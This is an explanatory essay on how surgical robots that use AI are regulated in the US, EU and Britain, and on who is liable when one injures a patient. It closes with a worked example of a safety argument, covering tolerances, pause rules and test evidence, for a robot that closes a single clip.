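The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most surgical robots are in the middle one. *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a 2025 paper by Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues for the surgeons' society SAGES, describes three routes to market.

| Route | When it applies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market | Maestro, which uses AI to move a laparoscopic camera; Paradigm, an AI guidance system for spine surgery |
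| De Novo classification | The device is new, with low to moderate risk | MIRA and Versius, robots that surgeons control by hand |
| Premarket approval | The device has high risk | An AI imaging system for checking the edges of tissue removed in breast surgery, under review in 2025 |

A device's route through FDA review depends heavily on whether a similar device already exists. MIRA and Versius had no close match, so they took the De Novo route even though the surgeon controls every instrument. Maestro can move the camera by itself but used the usually simpler 510(k) process.

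To get a 510(k) clearance, a manufacturer compares its device with an earlier one, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA can ask for clinical data but doesn't always require it, and most of the robots that Lee, Baker and colleagues counted had no such data.

Critics object that small changes can add up. A company might get clearance for a navigation display, then add a model that labels anatomy, then route planning, then a robotic arm that follows the route. Each version resembles the one before, but the arm does something very different from the original display. If each version could also lose 0.1 mm of accuracy without seeming different from the one before, the eleventh could be 1 mm less accurate than the first.

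Supporters can reply that a new trial for every revision would delay useful improvements, and that a reviewer who sees a worrying difference can reject the comparison. The FDA can also attach special controls, which are extra requirements for a particular type of device. Innolitics' *K231798* (2023), a copy of FDA data on a da Vinci clearance, quotes special controls for robots integrated with an operating table. They require clinical performance testing before sale, or a mix of testing before sale and surveillance afterwards. The measures include how often surgeons switch to another technique, which is useful because robot trials often omit it, but the requirement covers only that type of system.

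Manufacturers could answer much of the objection by comparing each new version with the first as well as the one before it, and reporting the total change in accuracy, stopping time and the tasks the robot performs by itself. This would reveal a slow decline without requiring a large trial for every update.

### Software changes agreed in advance

A manufacturer that retrains a model may need to make a new submission to the FDA. To avoid repeated submissions, it can agree a predetermined change control plan with the agency. The FDA has issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices. Each plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will test them and what results they must achieve, and assesses their benefits and risks.

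For example, a plan might let a manufacturer retrain the model that finds the bile duct if at least 95% of the new model's position errors on a fixed set of test videos stay below 2 mm. But if most of the videos show healthy gallbladders, the new model could pass even if it is worse than the old one on inflamed gallbladders. The plan should therefore set separate limits for difficult anatomy. The manufacturer should also repeat the fault tests on the whole robot, because a new model may change how often a pause rule stops the robot.

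Guzman and colleagues want such plans for many surgical AI devices, but say it is still unclear who is responsible for performance, monitoring and incident reports when one company makes the robot and another makes the software. The TruDi lawsuits raise a similar question, because Acclarent says it only distributed the system.

The FDA's draft guidance of September 2026 addresses surgical robots more directly, but FDA guidance contains only nonbinding recommendations, even when final.

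### Europe and Britain

The European Union regulates surgical robots under its Medical Device Regulation. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organization, called a notified body, must generally check the manufacturer's evidence before the device can go on sale. The regulation requires the manufacturer to reduce risks as far as possible and to limit the consequences of a single fault in the software or electronics. For devices with a measuring function, the manufacturer must state the limits of accuracy, which it sets and has to justify itself, as in the United States.

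The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk AI. This includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if a notified body has to assess the device. People must be able to oversee the system effectively, which includes staying aware of automation bias, overriding the system's output, and interrupting it so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the system must record events automatically.

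The Act also requires the organization that uses the system, usually a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". This is the clearest legal requirement for named authority in any of these rules, but it doesn't specify whether that person is the surgeon or the anesthesiologist, or who may let the robot resume.

The EU AI Act's human oversight duties apply only to systems that meet its definition of AI, which depends on the system inferring how to produce its output. A robot that uses machine learning to move a camera probably meets this definition. A robot that mills bone by following a fixed program may not, although it could do far more damage. The Medical Device Regulation still covers the milling robot, but doesn't impose the same explicit duties on human oversight.

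As adopted, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as 2 August 2028, and in December 2025 it proposed relying more on the medical device rules for AI in these devices. A manufacturer planning a launch therefore needs to check which date is in force and which of the Act's duties still apply directly.

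Britain regulates these robots under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, an amended set of rules based on earlier EU law. Manufacturers have to show that a device is safe and report serious incidents. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the regulations contain no duty to give named people the authority to oversee an AI system, so British hospitals have to decide in their own policies who has that authority.

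### What surgeons' organizations recommend

Guzman and colleagues propose three risk tiers for digital surgery. The lowest tier would cover planning software that gives no guidance during the operation. The middle tier would cover live guidance and robots that need human oversight. The top tier would cover autonomous systems and anything that can start an irreversible action by itself, and would require randomized trials.

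The principle is sensible because a surgeon can often correct a bad plan before cutting but can't reverse the cut. However, the paper's examples don't fit it well. The paper puts MIRA and Versius in the top tier, although surgeons control them by hand, and Maestro in the middle. Classifying each function separately would be clearer, since moving a camera and closing a clip could then fall into different tiers on the same robot.

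The paper also notes that there is no standard measure of registration accuracy. It says an error of 0.2 mm near the heart's arteries could be dangerous but cites no source. A co-author, Daniel Hashimoto, asked for a reference in a margin comment on the draft. The paper calls for "clear escalation procedures" when a device misses its performance thresholds, but this concerns monitoring after sale, not stopping a robot during an operation.

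Hashimoto also led the SAGES paper *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*. It recommends that each hospital set up a committee to review AI systems, audit their performance, and withdraw those that perform poorly. A senior official would oversee all the AI tools in clinical use. These measures would give someone authority over a robot between operations, when the surgeon may have none.

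The same paper proposes that surgeons be certified for each specific AI tool. Training would cover how the tool fails and when to override it, because practice with a tool that usually works teaches little about its failures. Developers would also build in limits that prevent the tool's use on unsuitable patients.

*Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (Jacobs, 2026), published in the American College of Surgeons' *Bulletin*, compares surgery with aviation, which became safer through common standards, training and certification, and calls for a similar effort. The article is a personal viewpoint, not College policy, and doesn't propose a tolerance or a pause rule. Jacobs also writes that surgical robots have reached level 4 autonomy, but Lee, Baker and colleagues found no cleared robot at that level. The autonomous gallbladder surgery that Jacobs cites appears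 to be SRT-H's work on excised pig organs.

Ethicists have proposed more direct rules. Jones and Bramstedt (2026), in *The Bot is Up!*, want surgeons to be able to override or stop the robot at all times, and robots to report uncertainty to the surgeon. Both are useful, although a robot can only report uncertainty that its software detects. Jones and Bramstedt also want the surgeon to remain ultimately accountable, which is harder to justify if the surgeon had no realistic chance to prevent a mistake.

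### Who is liable for an injury

In a malpractice case, the patient has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of care, meaning the skill and care that a reasonably competent specialist would have used. A surgeon who uses AI might be negligent for following its bad advice or for ignoring its good advice. The SAGES liability paper cites a survey in which members of the public blamed clinicians no less for an injury when the clinicians had rejected an AI's advice to depart from standard care.

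Suppose that a robot clips the main bile duct instead of the smaller duct that the surgeon intended to close. Several parties could be liable, depending on what went wrong:

- **Surgeon:** the screen showed the clip on the wrong duct, and a careful surgeon would have noticed before approving it.
- **Hospital:** the manufacturer had released a correction for a known fault, but the hospital had not installed it or trained its staff.
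- **Manufacturer:** the screen showed the right duct but the arm moved to the wrong one, or the manufacturer knew that the model often failed on inflamed tissue and did not warn anyone.

More than one party can be at fault for the same injury. The liability paper describes a bile duct injury that happens only because failures by the developer, the hospital and the surgeon combine. Manufacturers may also use contracts to disclaim liability or require a hospital to cover their losses.

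Courts have generally been reluctant to let doctors shift liability to a tool. According to the paper, they have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software, because doctors have a duty to verify critical information. Few precedents involve surgical AI. Surgeons mostly accept that they are responsible as the "captain of the ship".

In the United States, a device's route to market can affect whether a patient can sue the manufacturer. The Supreme Court has allowed many state-law claims over 510(k) devices but has barred many over devices with premarket approval. Moving autonomous robots to premarket approval, one of the routes that Guzman and colleagues propose for their top tier, would probably produce better evidence but could make it harder for injured patients to sue. More of the blame might then fall on surgeons and hospitals.

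By contrast, a new European Union product liability directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software. Injured people must prove that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. In a case like the TruDi lawsuits, these powers could help a patient obtain the system's logs.

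### When an action is too fast to check

Surgeons can fulfil their duty to verify only if they have time to do so. Suppose a robot closes a clip in half a second and the surgeon needs two seconds to notice a problem and decide to stop. The clip will have been closed for a second and a half before the surgeon reacts. A stop button would satisfy a rule that requires one, but it couldn't prevent an injury caused by closing the clip.

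Slowing the robot down helps only if there is enough room. Even at 2 mm per second, a tool travels 4 mm in two seconds, and many structures in keyhole surgery are closer to the tool than that.

The surgeon can check the plan before the robot moves, so it is fair to hold the surgeon responsible for approving a plan that was visibly wrong. Once the robot starts a fast movement, only the manufacturer's design can keep it within the approved plan. It would be fairer to hold the manufacturer responsible for departures that happen too quickly for a person to stop. Existing law doesn't clearly divide responsibility this way, and a surgeon could still face a claim for choosing to use the robot.

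This division would depend on a log that records what was on the screen when the surgeon approved the step, when the robot moved, and when anyone tried to stop it. The log would also have to record how long the surgeon looked at the plan. Otherwise, a manufacturer could ask for hundreds of approvals and treat each one as proof that the surgeon had checked.

### A safety argument for one clip

A manufacturer can combine these requirements in a safety argument, which links each claim about a device to the evidence for it. The FDA already recommends this approach for infusion pumps. Here is a simplified example for a future robot that closes one clip on the cystic duct, the small duct that surgeons close before removing a gallbladder. The nearby common bile duct must stay open.

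The claim is that, after the surgeon approves the position, the robot will close the clip on the cystic duct without catching the common bile duct. It covers only patients whose ducts the camera can show clearly.

**Tolerance.** The surgeon approves a position that leaves 4 mm between the clip applier and the common bile duct. If the arm moves at 2 mm per second and the software needs 0.2 seconds to stop it, it travels 0.4 mm before stopping. The manufacturer sets the tolerance at 3 mm toward the duct, which leaves a margin of 0.6 mm.

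With the example error budget, the robot would exceed the tolerance about once in 8,000 clips, or about once in 140 if a bent tool added a constant 1 mm in the dangerous direction. The manufacturer therefore has to check the tool's calibration before each operation. It also has to measure the ducts with the live camera, because overlays like those tested on the liver are far too inaccurate for this step.

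Tests on tissue should include breathing, blood and smoke. To show directly that the robot exceeds its tolerance no more than once in 8,000 clips, the manufacturer would need about 24,000 independent clips without a failure. In practice, it would have to combine fewer tests with measurements of each source of error, and state that the estimate for rare errors is uncertain.

Under the pause rule, the robot stops if the duct moves more than 1 mm after approval, two independent measurements of its position differ by more than 1 mm, the force is too high, or the camera loses sight of either duct. Before the clip touches the duct, the safe state is holding still with the jaws open. Once the jaws begin to squeeze, opening them could leave a loose clip, so the robot should hold its grip and let the surgeon decide.

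Engineers would test the rule by causing these problems on purpose. If the robot stopped correctly in all of 299 independent tests, they could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. If a dangerous deviation happened once in 1,000 clips, the rule would then miss one in at most about 1 in 100,000 clips, provided that the tests were typical of real deviations.

The surgeon confirms which duct is which and approves the position. Anyone in the room may stop the robot. It may resume only after a new measurement, and only if both the surgeon and whoever can check why it stopped agree.

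The evidence for this part has to come from testing people. Researchers could test surgeons on a mix of correct and incorrect plans, and run drills in which someone other than the surgeon notices the problem. Identifying the duct is the most important check, because a clip the robot places within 0.1 mm of its target will still injure the patient if the target is the wrong duct.

The table compares the argument with existing rules.

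| Part of the argument | What existing rules demand | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The manufacturer must state the intended use | Whether to make a separate claim for each automated step |
| Tolerance | ISO 14971 requires criteria for acceptable risk; the AI Act requires providers to declare accuracy | The number of millimetres, and how to test accuracy in moving tissue |
| Pause rule | The AI Act requires a way to interrupt high-risk AI; IEC 80601-2-77 defines a protective stop | Which deviations must stop an autonomous step, and how many false alarms are acceptable |
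| Named authority | The AI Act requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority | Who may stop and who may resume |
| Evidence | Regulators require evidence of safety and performance, sometimes from patients | How many deliberate faults to test, and whether to test how well surgeons catch wrong plans |
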